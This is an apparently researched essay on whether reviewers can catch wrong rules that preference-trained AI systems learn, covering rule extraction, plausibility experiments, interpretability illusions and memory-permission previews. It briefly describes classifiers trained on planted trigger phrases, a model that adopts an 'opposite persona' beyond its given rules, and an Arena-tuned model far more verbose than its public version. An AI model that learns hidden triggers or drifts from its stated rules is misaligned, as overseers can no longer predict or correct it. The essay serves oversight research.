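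Approval is riskier, because the model may learn something other than what the reviewer had in mind. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples, and these answers seemed to lose because sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. A reviewer might reasonably approve a dislike of irrelevant advice, but a reward model trained on the same votes could learn to mark down sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it.

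When a rule describes a trained model, the reviewer is judging the outcome of training. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measures both data and models by "strength", which is agreement beyond chance multiplied by coverage. If chance agreement is 50%, strength equals (*a* − *b*)/*N*, where *a* − *b* is the score that Inverse Constitutional AI uses for ranking and *N* is the number of comparisons. For data, *a* counts the cases where people chose the answer with more of a trait, and *b* counts those where they chose the answer with less. For a model, *a* counts the cases where its answer has more of the trait than another model's answer, and *b* counts those where it has less.

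In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, verbosity had a strength of 0.16, which indicates a mild preference for longer answers. The same toolkit compared two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, one entered on Chatbot Arena and the other released to the public. Verbosity had a strength of 0.97, so the Arena version gave the more verbose answer in at least 97% of cases. The two figures come from different comparisons and don't prove that the votes caused the verbosity. But someone who approved a slight preference for longer answers would not have approved a model that is so consistently verbose. A developer who objects to the behavior described in such a comparison still has to find the cause and retrain the model. The description also holds only for the prompts and the rival model in the test.

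A reviewer's approval has the most direct effect when the system executes the rule. Deleting a rule from AutoRule's list removes it from the next training run. However, the total reward still includes the reward model's score, which is learned from preference data that may favour the same trait. If a reviewer deleted a rule favouring long answers, the reward model could still reward length. A model also has to read each executed rule, and may misapply it.

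### When a model departs from the text

The clearest evidence on misapplied rules is still the AlpacaEval test with reversed labels, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to apply the rules that GPT-4o had written. Findeis and colleagues ran it at two sizes:

| Model | Comparisons in the test | Agreement without rules | Agreement with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65 | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65 | 35.9% | 39.5% |
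| GPT-4o | 324 | 33.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 324 | 45.8% | 54.2% |

In the smaller test, GPT-3.5-Turbo still mostly chose the answers that people had liked, so its agreement was below chance. In the larger one, it was slightly above chance. The model could follow unwelcome rules in a simpler setting. On 30 invented comparisons that rewarded false, useless and rude answers, its agreement rose from 0% without rules to 84.4% with them. Those comparisons followed three blunt principles, whereas real answers differ in many ways at once, which probably made it easier for the model to keep choosing as it would without the rules.

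Two models from Anthropic did better with one set of GPT-4o's rules. Claude 3 Opus reached 58.9% and Claude 3 Haiku 59.7%, but GPT-4o itself reached 70% with the same set. All these models are now several generations old, and newer ones may follow such rules much more closely, so the percentages are of historical interest. The practical difficulty may remain, because developers often use a small, cheap model to apply the rules, as Wang and Xiong did when they chose Llama-3-8B-Instruct over DeepSeek-R1.

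High agreement doesn't prove that a model is following the text of the rules. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few rules opposed to a model's habits may bring out an "opposite persona", which reverses its judgement even in cases that none of the rules cover. This is a conjecture, but inverting GPT-4o's ordinary choices would have matched 72.3% of the reversed labels, more than the rules achieved. If the conjecture is right, a reviewer who approved five specific rules would have changed the model's behaviour much more widely than those rules describe.

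AutoRule's checking model marks a rule as satisfied only if the answer is also concise, whether or not the rule mentions length. A rule that requires thorough explanations would in effect require them to be concise too, and a reviewer who saw only the list of rules wouldn't know. The checks were also not fully consistent. When Wang and Xiong repeated them 100 times on 36 answers, the model gave its more common verdict about 83% of the time, so about one check in six contradicted the majority. They regard this as a high degree of consistency, though the lowest possible figure is 50%.

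The simplest way to apply rules is to put them in a chatbot's prompt, and Henneking and Beger tried this with two extracted constitutions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers became shorter, probably because both constitutions included rules about clarity or brevity. But an automated judge preferred these answers to the model's ordinary ones only 46.7% of the time, with a standard error of about five points, so there was no clear improvement. The model evidently followed some of the rules in each constitution, but the test can't show whether it followed the others. An assistant that copies stored preferences into its prompt works similarly. A user can find a correctly worded rule in its memory and still not know whether the rule will affect the next answer.

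## Can people tell a wrong rule from a right one by reading it?

People have caught at least one dangerous rule just by reading it, though that rule predicted what would happen to patients rather than what anyone preferred. In the mid-1990s, a project involving several American institutions compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

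*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) retells the story and explains that the pattern was real. Patients with both asthma and pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent these patients home.

The rule was too broad because it held for patients who received the usual care but would have failed once a hospital used it to decide who got that care. Held-out data from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had also gone to intensive care.

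Doctors could immediately see that the rule looked wrong because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They also knew how hospitals treat pneumonia patients with asthma, which explained why the data suggested the opposite. Someone who knew neither fact might have taken the rule for a medical discovery. Few preference rules can be checked against such firm knowledge. For example, nothing a developer knows about the world contradicts either "prefers answers with numbered lists" or "prefers answers without numbered lists".

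The story also doesn't include how many rules the doctors read or how many wrong ones they missed. Neural networks had predicted deaths better than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77, but the project chose logistic regression for real patients because the networks might have learned other patterns like the asthma one, and nobody could read them to find out. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on pneumonia data from that period, it again learned that asthma lowers risk.

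### When readers agree

Researchers have tested rule reading more systematically with text classifiers, which sort passages into categories. In *DISCO*, Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024) extracted rules that link a phrase to a classifier's output. One rule, from a model trained on film reviews, was that the words "this film" lead to a negative verdict. Their software first finds phrases that are common in the training data and strongly associated with one output. It then places each phrase in a neutral context and keeps the rule only if the classifier still tends to give the same output.

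Every rule on the final list had passed that check, so it was probably a fair description of what the classifier did. Four machine-learning developers independently judged whether the classifier ought to do it, which makes this a study of unwanted rules. They marked a rule as a "wrong reason" if they couldn't understand it or found it implausible for the task.

Zhang and colleagues measured how far the four agreed using Fleiss' kappa:

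κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The results varied widely:

- On MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the developers agreed completely.
- On CLIMATE-FEVER, where the classifier decides whether a document is relevant to a claim about the climate, kappa was at least 0.54 for two of the three models. If chance agreement were 50%, that would mean that a typical pair of developers agreed on at least 77% of the rules.
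- On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, kappa for one model was −0.041, or about 48% agreement on the same assumption.

The rules explain much of the difference. Those from MultiRC included the string "? I!" and a link between "of the world trade center" and the answer "false", which nobody would defend. Those from SST-2 were often very short, such as the rule that "n't" signals a negative review. A developer could call that rule wrong because "I couldn't stop laughing" is praise, or reasonable because complaints tend to contain negatives. Learned preference rules are more like the "n't" rule than the MultiRC examples, because many of them are partly right.

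Even complete agreement doesn't show that the developers were correct. A reason counted as "wrong" if a reader found it incomprehensible or implausible, so there was no independent answer to check the reader's judgment against. Four people can also agree that a rule is fine because they all lack the same knowledge. Four readers who had never worked in a hospital, for example, might have accepted the asthma rule.

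Elsewhere in their work, Zhang and colleagues planted errors by adding nonsense phrases, including "ike hurricane october precipitation", to the training data so that the classifiers would learn to rely on them. Their software found every planted phrase on MultiRC, which the paper reports as a "100% detection rate". But the four developers saw only rules from the clean data, so this figure applies only to the software. If the developers' lists had included the planted rules, the study could also have measured human detection, although the hurricane phrase would have been easy to spot.

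### Ratings without an answer key

Movva and colleagues studied learned rules directly by asking people to read descriptions drawn from preference data. Three machine-learning researchers from outside the team rated 47 features, all statistically significant predictors of people's choices. They found 41 (87%) helpful and all 47 interpretable.

This is encouraging for a developer who wonders whether such descriptions are worth reading, but it doesn't provide a detection rate, because nobody had established which of the 47 descriptions were wrong. If five were wrong, the six features that the raters did not find helpful might include all five or none of them, so the detection rate could be 100% or 0%. If none were wrong, a rater who approved every description would have made no mistakes.

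A description of a rule can be helpful even when the system should not follow that rule, as with LMArena voters' dislike of refusals. Asking people whether a description is helpful therefore can't show whether the system should follow the rule or whether the rule is only useful to know about.

Movva and colleagues could have given the raters wrong descriptions to find by mixing in some that had failed the automated check. The raters might well have missed them, because a failed description can still be a fluent sentence about a believable difference between two answers. The error is in how the description fits the data, which raters can't judge from the wording alone.

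No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have mixed wrong preference rules with sound ones and counted how many of the wrong ones people rejected. The prompt-optimisation experiment by Biddulph and colleagues came close, but it used a language model instead of people to remove the bad instructions.

### What makes a rule sound right

If readers can't check a rule against anything they know, they have to go by how convincing it sounds. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, studied this in five crowdsourcing experiments with 390 participants and 2,958 judgements. They used ordinary prediction rules, not preference rules, about quality of life in cities, traffic accident rates in countries, film ratings, and whether mushrooms are poisonous.

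In the main experiments, participants saw two rules at a time and said which was more plausible and how strongly they felt about it. The two usually differed in length but fitted the data about equally well. In one pair, a short rule classified a mushroom as edible by its smell alone, while a longer one required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. Fürnkranz and colleagues chose subjects that participants would understand but could not reliably judge, and told them they didn't need to check whether the rules were correct. The experiments therefore measure how much a rule's presentation sways people who can't tell whether it is true, and they too give no rate at which people detect wrong rules.

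Longer rules had an advantage in two of the four subjects. Fürnkranz and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. τ was 0.37 for mushrooms, 0.20 for cities, and close to zero for traffic and films. Shorter rules had no advantage in any subject.

People seem to prefer longer rules partly because they misread "and". Each added condition makes a rule apply to fewer cases, but in everyday speech "friends and colleagues" is a bigger group than "friends". Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment for cities and mushrooms with an entry quiz that tested whether participants understood the logical meaning of "and". The share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) and weakened for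 mushrooms (0.28). The quiz may have removed careless readers as well as correcting a misunderstanding, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from understanding "and".

Preference rules can be ambiguous in the same way. "Prefers short answers to questions about code and data" could cover questions about either topic or only questions that involve both. A reviewer may approve the rule with one meaning in mind, and the system may then misapply it by using the other.

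In the next experiment, participants also saw each film rule's accuracy and the number of films it covered. With these figures visible, they favoured the rule with the higher accuracy (τ rose from 0.00 to 0.24). The number of films covered made no detectable difference (τ was −0.08, compared with −0.07 when the figures were hidden).

In one pair from the experiment, the first rule was that English-language films get bad ratings, and it was right for 518 of 995 films (52%). The second was that English-language films released in 2010 get bad ratings, and it was right for 29 of 55 (53%). Neither rule is clearly better than tossing a coin, and the one-point difference is no evidence that the second is better, because the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way for 55 films and about three for 995. Someone who looks only at the percentages will still lean slightly towards the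 second rule.

Reviewers who weigh the percentage and ignore the count would be poor at catching rules that arose by chance. They would put the AlpacaEval rule about "ambiguous or non-committal language", which is based on a single comparison, near the top of the list. The evidence for this habit comes from only 160 judgements about one subject, though, and a reviewer with statistical training might do better.

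In the fourth experiment, other participants rated how relevant each condition was to the outcome, and rules generally seemed more plausible if they contained a highly rated condition. The rating of a rule's most relevant condition mattered more than the average across its conditions. Plausibility had a correlation of 0.31 with that top rating for cities, but relevance had no clear effect for traffic. Some ratings came from very few people (six for one set of traffic attributes), so the exact values should be treated with caution. If the pattern holds for preferences, people might approve the rule "prefer the answer that is accurate and uses bold headings" only because it includes "accurate". The fifth experiment tested whether well-known subjects made a rule more plausible, measuring fame by the links between Wikipedia articles, and found no significant effect.

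Sound rules can also look wrong. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people rated rules about the quality of life in cities. People liked the rule that a city scores well if it has hosted the Summer Olympics, but disliked the rule that a city scores well if it has at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000. Both rules separated good cities from bad ones well in the data. A reviewer who rejects rules because they seem odd will therefore reject some sound ones, including unexpected rules from which a developer may have learned something new.

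### Knowing what to look for

Doctors recognised the problem with the asthma rule without being warned that the data contained a misleading pattern. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much such a warning helps in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their experiment used image classifiers and visual explanations rather than written rules, so it is only indirectly relevant to rule review, but unlike the rating studies, it included models with a known fault.

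The models identified dog breeds. Adebayo and colleagues made some of them faulty by adding an irrelevant signal, such as a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, to the training photos of one breed. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to photos of other breeds made it switch its answer to the linked breed more than 85% of the time. Models without the fault switched less than 10% of the time.

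The 200 participants ranged from machine-learning researchers to people with no experience of the field, and about half had trained a model themselves. Some of them learned in advance that a model might rely on such signals, while others did not. They saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions:

- Heat maps highlight the parts of a photo that most affected the prediction.
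- Concept scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on a quality that the user names, such as floppy ears or stripes.
- Influential examples are the training photos that contributed most to a prediction.

Participants then said how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median answers were:

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
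|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the group that saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty models, and only when warned what kind of fault to expect. Most participants who got the warning still gave the faulty model a middling or favourable rating.

The one success in the table may not mean that the warning helped people tell the faulty model from the sound one. Among people who saw concept scores, the median ratings of both models were one point lower with a warning, so the gap between the models stayed at one point. In signal detection terms, the warning may have changed their response bias but not their sensitivity. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, but a warning that makes reviewers suspicious of everything would raise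 the false-alarm rate along with the detection rate.

Concept scores are also limited to the concepts a user thinks of. A user who doesn't suspect that a hospital's tag on an X-ray is influencing a diagnosis won't ask for the tag's score. Heat maps don't require the user to guess, but in the automated part of the study they often highlighted the tag even in models that weren't using it.

Learned rules have an advantage over heat maps because a rule such as "prefers answers with emojis" names the feature outright, whereas someone looking at a heat map has to notice the stripes. But a rule can sound reasonable and still be misleading. Readers will probably approve "prefers thorough answers" unless they know that voters tend to reward length and so wonder whether the rule is really about thoroughness. People can also miss mistakes in a model that is easy to read. Adebayo and colleagues cite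 a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018), in which participants struggled to spot the errors of a simple house-price model even though they could see the weight it gave to each feature.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) offered a partial reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, testing whether the explanations contain enough information to expose a fault, regardless of whether people notice it. They replaced the human viewer with a second machine-learning model that predicted from an explanation whether it came from a faulty classifier.

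Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 faulty and 100 sound classifiers for each of three irrelevant signals. The stand-in viewer learned from the explanations of 70 classifiers of each kind, and they then tested it on the remaining 30 of each. On a collection of simple drawn shapes, it was right between 71% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Influential examples were the most informative kind of explanation, at 80% to 89%. The stand-in often succeeded even when the image being explained did not contain the signal, which is the situation a reviewer faces when they don't know what the signal is.

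These results place the problem with the people reading the explanations, not with the explanations themselves. Cardozo and colleagues say that the information is often imperceptible to human users. The comparison also favors the software, because the stand-in had been trained on labelled explanations from 140 classifiers before its test, and all the faulty ones shared the fault it would later have to find. A person reviewing a new list of preference rules has no such training set, and a new wrong rule may not resemble earlier ones.

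Another of their tests used artificial explanations designed to be ideal. The stand-in did no better than chance when the image had no irrelevant signal and came from a category that had never been linked to one, because faulty and sound classifiers gave the same explanation. Over-broad preference rules are hard to detect for the same reason when every example comes from the area where the rule holds.

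### Who is reading

The studies used different reviewers on different tasks, and none compared several kinds of reviewer on the same list of learned rules, so ranking them would be guesswork. It is easier to say what each kind of reviewer knows and which wrong rules that knowledge could expose.

**Crowd workers** bring little beyond general knowledge. In the plausibility experiments, they were influenced by a rule's length, by a percentage and by a single condition that looked relevant, and many failed a quiz on the meaning of "and". They had passed quality checks based on their earlier work, so carelessness doesn't fully explain these results. The experiments also avoided subjects they could judge well. They might do better on rules about everyday matters, such as whether an answer is rude.

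**Developers** know what the system is for, and a reviewer needs to know that to recognise an unwanted rule. Those who work with preference data may also know its usual biases. The four developers who read Zhang and colleagues' rules agreed on which were nonsense but disagreed about debatable ones. Such disagreement is useful in a review if the developers notice it and discuss the rule, but a developer reviewing alone won't find out that a colleague would have decided differently.

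**Domain experts** have had the best single success, but they also have biases. Fürnkranz and colleagues recount a study by Kononenko (1993) in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that listed the weight of every factor for and against a diagnosis. In later medical work by Gamberger and Lavrač (2003), experts found rules more plausible when the software listed additional factors that pointed the same way. An expert may therefore reject a rule that predicts well because it leaves out what a colleague would have mentioned. A specialist could easily find the ten-word rules of Inverse Constitutional AI simplistic.

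How much detail a reader wants also depends on how well they know the subject. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare models of different sizes. The students found larger models easier to understand when they were expected to know the subject, and smaller models easier when they were not.

It is also unclear who the domain expert is for a preference rule. A doctor can judge whether it is good medicine for a medical chatbot to follow the rule "prefers answers that recommend seeing a specialist", but has no special insight into why thousands of strangers voted for such answers or whether they would again.

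**The person whose preferences the system learned** is the reviewer most like the doctors in the asthma case. Those doctors knew how the records had come about, and users often know why they made their own choices. A user can say that they picked short replies because they were reading on a phone that week, or that they corrected one piece of code to satisfy a client. These reasons reveal that a rule is too broad, and no other reviewer knows them.

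However, people struggle to describe their own reasoning accurately, as Movva and colleagues note, citing a classic psychology paper by Nisbett and Wilson (1977). When they compared their features with 5,000 written explanations from annotators, each feature matched between 32 and 866 of them. A feature that few people mention may have little influence on their choices, or it may influence them without their noticing. People also misjudge the effects of rules they have chosen themselves, as half of Tonni and Shahid's participants did when predicting what a memory setting would allow.

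Users may also reject an accurate rule, such as "prefers answers that agree with them", because it is unflattering. They are probably wise to reject it if the assistant would follow it as an instruction, since few people would choose to be flattered, but the rule may still describe their past choices correctly.

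## Does seeing the supporting evidence help?

A reviewer who can't judge a rule from its wording can look at the choices behind it. The obvious display, a short list of comparisons in which the rule picked the answer people chose, can make almost any rule look good. On Chatbot Arena, the rule "Select the response that contains redundant information" favoured one answer in about 655 comparisons, and voters went against it in 60% of them. It still matched the voter in about 260, so software could show a reviewer 200 real votes that agree with it.

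How much ten examples reveal about a rule's accuracy depends on how the software chose them. The verbosity rule is 57.1% accurate. If the software drew ten comparisons at random from those the rule covers, all ten would agree with the rule in only about one in 270 samples (0.571^10), so ten agreements would suggest that the rule is much more accurate than 57.1%. If the software picked only comparisons that agree with the rule, all ten would agree however inaccurate the rule was.

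Also showing a rule's failures would expose a weak rule, but it wouldn't help with a rule that has no failures yet. For the user with 12 choices about code, a complete list of the evidence would support whichever rule the system proposed, "prefers short replies" or "prefers short replies about code".

Hardly any of the research on this problem involves learned preference rules. The closest work is about permissions for an assistant's memory, and the rest is about robots, price predictions and the inner workings of a language model.

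### Rules that the examples leave open

Computer scientists call the set of all rules consistent with the examples seen so far a version space:

V = {h in H : h(x) = y for every example (x, y) seen so far}

- H is the set of candidate rules, and h is one of them.
- x is a case, such as a pair of replies, and y is the recorded outcome.
- V is the version space, the candidates that have got every example right.

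An example shrinks the version space only if some of the remaining rules get it wrong. A distinguishing test is a case on which the remaining rules disagree, so any answer counts against at least one of them.

Suppose that in each of the user's 12 pairs, the longer reply also explained the code and the shorter one didn't. A third rule, "prefers replies without explanations", then fits the choices too. Three new pairs of replies would affect the three rules differently:

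| New pair of replies | "Prefers short replies" | "Prefers short replies about code" | "Prefers replies without explanations" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code: short without an explanation, or long with one | Short | Short | Short |
| Code: short with an explanation, or long without one | Short | Short | Long |
| Medical question: short or long, both with an explanation | Short | No prediction | No prediction |

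The pair in the top row is a thirteenth example of the same kind, so it eliminates none of the three rules. The other two pairs can distinguish all three. A display of supporting evidence would contain only pairs like the one in the top row, because the user has never seen the other two.

A yes-or-no test can at best halve the number of remaining candidate rules, so identifying one of K rules may take at least log₂ K tests, rounded up. This means at least three tests for six rules and four for twelve.

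Real choices are noisier than this. Taken literally, the definition drops a rule after one exception, so the verbosity rule would probably have been dropped within its first few votes. With noisy choices, a test changes the odds between rules without eliminating any. If two rules make opposite predictions and the user follows the true one 90% of the time, a single test multiplies the odds in favour of the rule that predicted the user's choice by nine. A reviewer therefore needs more tests when choices are noisy, but the same cases are worth showing.

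### A preview that hides the difference

Tonni and Shahid applied this reasoning to their editor for an assistant's memory. For the desk bought for a temporary workspace, a rule specifies whether the assistant may mention the purchase when asked and which of three recommendation settings applies (none, the original task or any task), so there are 2 × 3 = 6 possible rules. If the person stated an explicit preference instead, the rule also specifies whether the assistant may treat it as lasting, so there are 12 possible rules.

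An editor can confirm the chosen rule by previewing one request that it allows and one that it blocks. For example, the preview might show that the assistant will use the desk to suggest a matching shelf but won't claim that the buyer generally prefers pale wood. This may reassure the buyer, but a rule limited to the workspace and a rule allowing any task would produce the same preview, so the buyer still doesn't know whether the desk will influence advice about a new home.

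Tonni and Shahid then counted how many previews have this weakness. Their editor recognises 16 kinds of request, and for a one-off purchase, all six rules block 12 of them. Suppose the buyer has allowed the assistant to recall the desk and to use it for the original task. Three requests are then allowed and 13 blocked, and pairing each allowed request with each blocked one gives 39 possible previews. Only one of the blocked requests, a recommendation for another task, would be allowed under a different rule. The other 12 appear in 36 of the previews, where the blocked example eliminates no rules. On average, 3.2 of the six rules remain possible after a preview, and no preview narrows them down to one. For an explicit preference, 44 of 48 previews have the same weakness.

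These counts cover the available previews, and a careful designer could always choose one of the better three. Tonni and Shahid didn't at first. In all 12 scenarios they had written themselves, the blocked example was one that no rule allows.

Three tests identify the rule for a one-off purchase: a request to recall the desk, a recommendation for the original task and a recommendation for another task. An explicit preference needs a fourth test, of whether it counts as lasting. Both figures are the lowest possible, given the logarithm of the number of possible rules. More tests are needed when permissions depend on each other or expire. In a more elaborate version, a fixed checklist needs six tests for 25 possible rules and nine for 77. A system that chooses each test based on the last answer needs at most five and seven, respectively.

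A common way to choose tests is to split the remaining rules as evenly as possible. This removes rules quickly but may not answer the question that the person cares about. For an explicit preference, Tonni and Shahid compared several pairs of tests:

| Two tests | Rules left, of 12 | Shows whether the assistant will use the memory for another task? |
|---|---|---|
| The original preview | 6 | No |
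| The two most even splits | 3 | No |
| The preview's allowed use, plus a recommendation for another task | 4 | Yes |

The even splits leave the fewest rules, but the three that remain differ only in how far recommendations may reach. A buyer worried about that reach has learned nothing about it from two well-chosen tests. The number of remaining rules is therefore, on its own, a poor measure of a display.

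All 20 people in the pilot saw a weak preview, and half of them then misjudged their own rule. Five were wrong about a lamp for the workspace, and six were wrong or unsure about a bookcase for a new apartment. Four people expected their rule to allow a use that it blocks, and four made the opposite mistake, so making the assistant more cautious by default would not have fixed the problem.

The pilot can't show that a better preview would have helped, because nobody saw one. Its results fit with those of Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 18 people for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. Some users thought an assistant's memory ended with the conversation, while others thought it became part of the training data. A preview is unlikely to correct such basic misunderstandings.

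### Examples and details that mislead

Misleading examples can be quite convincing, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). BERT is an early language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers, called neurons. The researchers picked one neuron and looked at the ten sentences that gave it the highest value. If the sentences had something in common, the neuron presumably detected it.

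For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with dates, while those from a collection of novels described people taking out or holding up objects such as a business card. Anyone who had seen only the Quora sentences would have had a clear and well-supported explanation of the neuron that was wrong for the other two sources.

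Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sets had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets made up of a neuron's highest-ranked sentences, compared with 14% of sets drawn at random. But they also found one in 82% of the sets made up of the highest-ranked sentences for an arbitrary mixture of the 768 numbers, which nobody had reason to think meaningful. Across the four sources, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

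Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed annotator error as one cause, but most of the patterns were real. BERT gives similar numbers to similar sentences, so a neuron's top ten sentences from one dataset tend to resemble each other, whatever the neuron does on other datasets. Each dataset also covers only a narrow range of language. The explanations were in effect over-broad rules, and the researchers advised testing every explanation on several datasets.

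BERT is old, and newer models may behave differently. But the danger for learned rules comes from the procedure, and developers still use similar ones. Movva and colleagues, for example, base each description on only five pairs of answers. They check each description afterwards, but one that passes on one dataset can fail on another.

More detail about a model can also distract people from its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, including the $350,000 it added per bathroom. Others saw the same prediction without the calculation. The model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high.

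In the first two experiments, people who could see the calculation corrected this price less than people who couldn't. They were better at predicting a simple model's output, so they did understand it, but that didn't help them notice when it was wrong. Part of the reason may be that participants guessed the model's output before giving their own estimates. Those who understood the model guessed a price that was too high and may then have kept their own estimates close to it.

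In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and transparency no longer did any harm. The fourth experiment removed this step, and the harm returned. It disappeared again when participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message also improved people's estimates overall. Transparency therefore made people worse at catching errors only under some conditions. A reviewer who sees a rule's figures and examples may overlook an odd case unless something draws attention to it, and forming an opinion beforehand may help.

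The participants were members of the public correcting a single price, which is a different task from a developer reviewing preference rules. Still, the experiments give some reason not to show all the information the system has about a rule on the review screen.

### When an explanation exposes the gap

An explanation can be more useful than another example if it shows how a system would treat a case that the data lack. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns from human drivers. In the data, drivers always stop for a pedestrian walking two dogs, and dogs never appear alone. At least four reward functions, or ways of scoring behaviour, fit this record:

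- The car stops for pedestrians and ignores dogs.
- It stops for pedestrians accompanied by dogs.
- It stops for pedestrians or dogs.
- It stops for every object, including leaves and plastic bags.

Suppose a car is meant to stop for pedestrians or dogs. Watching it stop for someone walking a dog doesn't show whether it has learned to stop for both or only one. But if the car also shows how much each object contributed to its decision, and the dog contributed almost nothing, a tester can infer that the car may not stop for a stray dog, without having to think of that case first.

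When the tester rejects an explanation, the system offers another from a different reward function that fits the data, and the tester picks the one closer to the right reasoning. The system then updates its estimate of the reward function and tries again. In an idealised case where the explanations are random and the tester never makes a mistake, each comparison halves the remaining possibilities on average, so four comparisons would remove over 90% of them and seven over 99%.

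Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five simulated settings, including the one with the dog walker. In the simpler settings, the ordinary method stopped improving after 128 examples of recorded behaviour, because further examples came from the same source and contained no new situations. Feedback on explanations improved predictions in all five settings, often to the level of a system given the intended reward.

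The description of the experiments mentions no human participants, and the results are averages over 60 randomised runs, so the feedback almost certainly came from software that had access to the right answer. The experiments show that explanations can contain the missing information, but not that people would use it correctly. One wrong answer could permanently rule out the correct reward function, because the method for simple rewards gives zero probability to any reward function that contradicts the tester.

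The type of explanation also mattered. When explanations showed how strongly each feature affected the score but not whether it raised or lowered it, the system in the dog-walking setting learned that dogs were important but didn't learn to avoid them. Its average penalty was 15.6, compared with 4.2 for the ordinary method and 2.0 for the best possible behaviour. A preference display that reported only that "length matters" would also leave out the direction.

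Studies with real people have had more modest results. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 124 non-experts an AI system playing a simple strategy game. Some participants saw which parts of the game most influenced the system's choices, some saw bars for the types of reward it predicted, and others saw both or neither. Only those who saw both understood the system significantly better than those who saw neither.

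*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) divides explanations of a system's reward function into two kinds. One states the features that the reward depends on and their weights, and the other demonstrates the resulting behaviour. Sanneman and Shah expected statements to work better in simple settings and demonstrations in complex ones. They proposed an experiment with four measures of understanding, none of which relies on people's own opinion of how well they have understood. People describe the system's priorities in their own words, pick the relevant features from a list, choose the behaviour the system would rate highest, and demonstrate the best behaviour themselves. Sanneman and Shah published a comparison of reward explanations, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, in 2022.

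Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, directly compared a robot's statement with a demonstration of its behavior. Twelve people taught a robot arm to carry a mug across a table by guiding it through the movement. The robot had already learned from demonstrations that neglected one of four goals, such as staying away from a laptop. Before teaching it again, participants received no guidance, watched the robot perform the task, or heard it name the goal it was uncertain about.

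People who watched the robot often misidentified the problem, even though they knew all four goals. Those who heard the goal named mostly focused on it. Their demonstrations improved the robot's score by about 2% of the possible range, while demonstrations in the other two conditions lowered it slightly.

The advantage depended on how the robot used the new demonstrations. It gave extra weight to the named goal, which it could do only because it had information about what people had been told to focus on. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The robot also named the right goal every time, which a real system might not do. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance, so people's preferences were a poor guide to which display worked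 best.

### What a reviewer should see

These findings suggest that the display should contain much more than supporting evidence. Because they come from related tasks, a developer would need to test such a display on real rules with known errors.

Every rule should come with counts of the choices it matched, contradicted and made no prediction about. Ming, Qu and Bertini's *RuleMatrix* (2018) displays each classification rule's accuracy and the amount of data behind it, and lets users hide rules that fall below a chosen level of either. Since the crowd workers in the plausibility experiments ignored counts, a display should probably also label the most weakly supported rules in words, such as "based on one comparison".

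A random sample of the comparisons that a rule covers gives an unbiased picture of how well the rule performs. In a sample of 20 for the verbosity rule, the reviewer would see about 11 agreements and nine exceptions. But small samples can miss rarer problems. If a rule fails on a type of request that makes up 5% of the comparisons, a sample of 20 will contain no such request 36% of the time.

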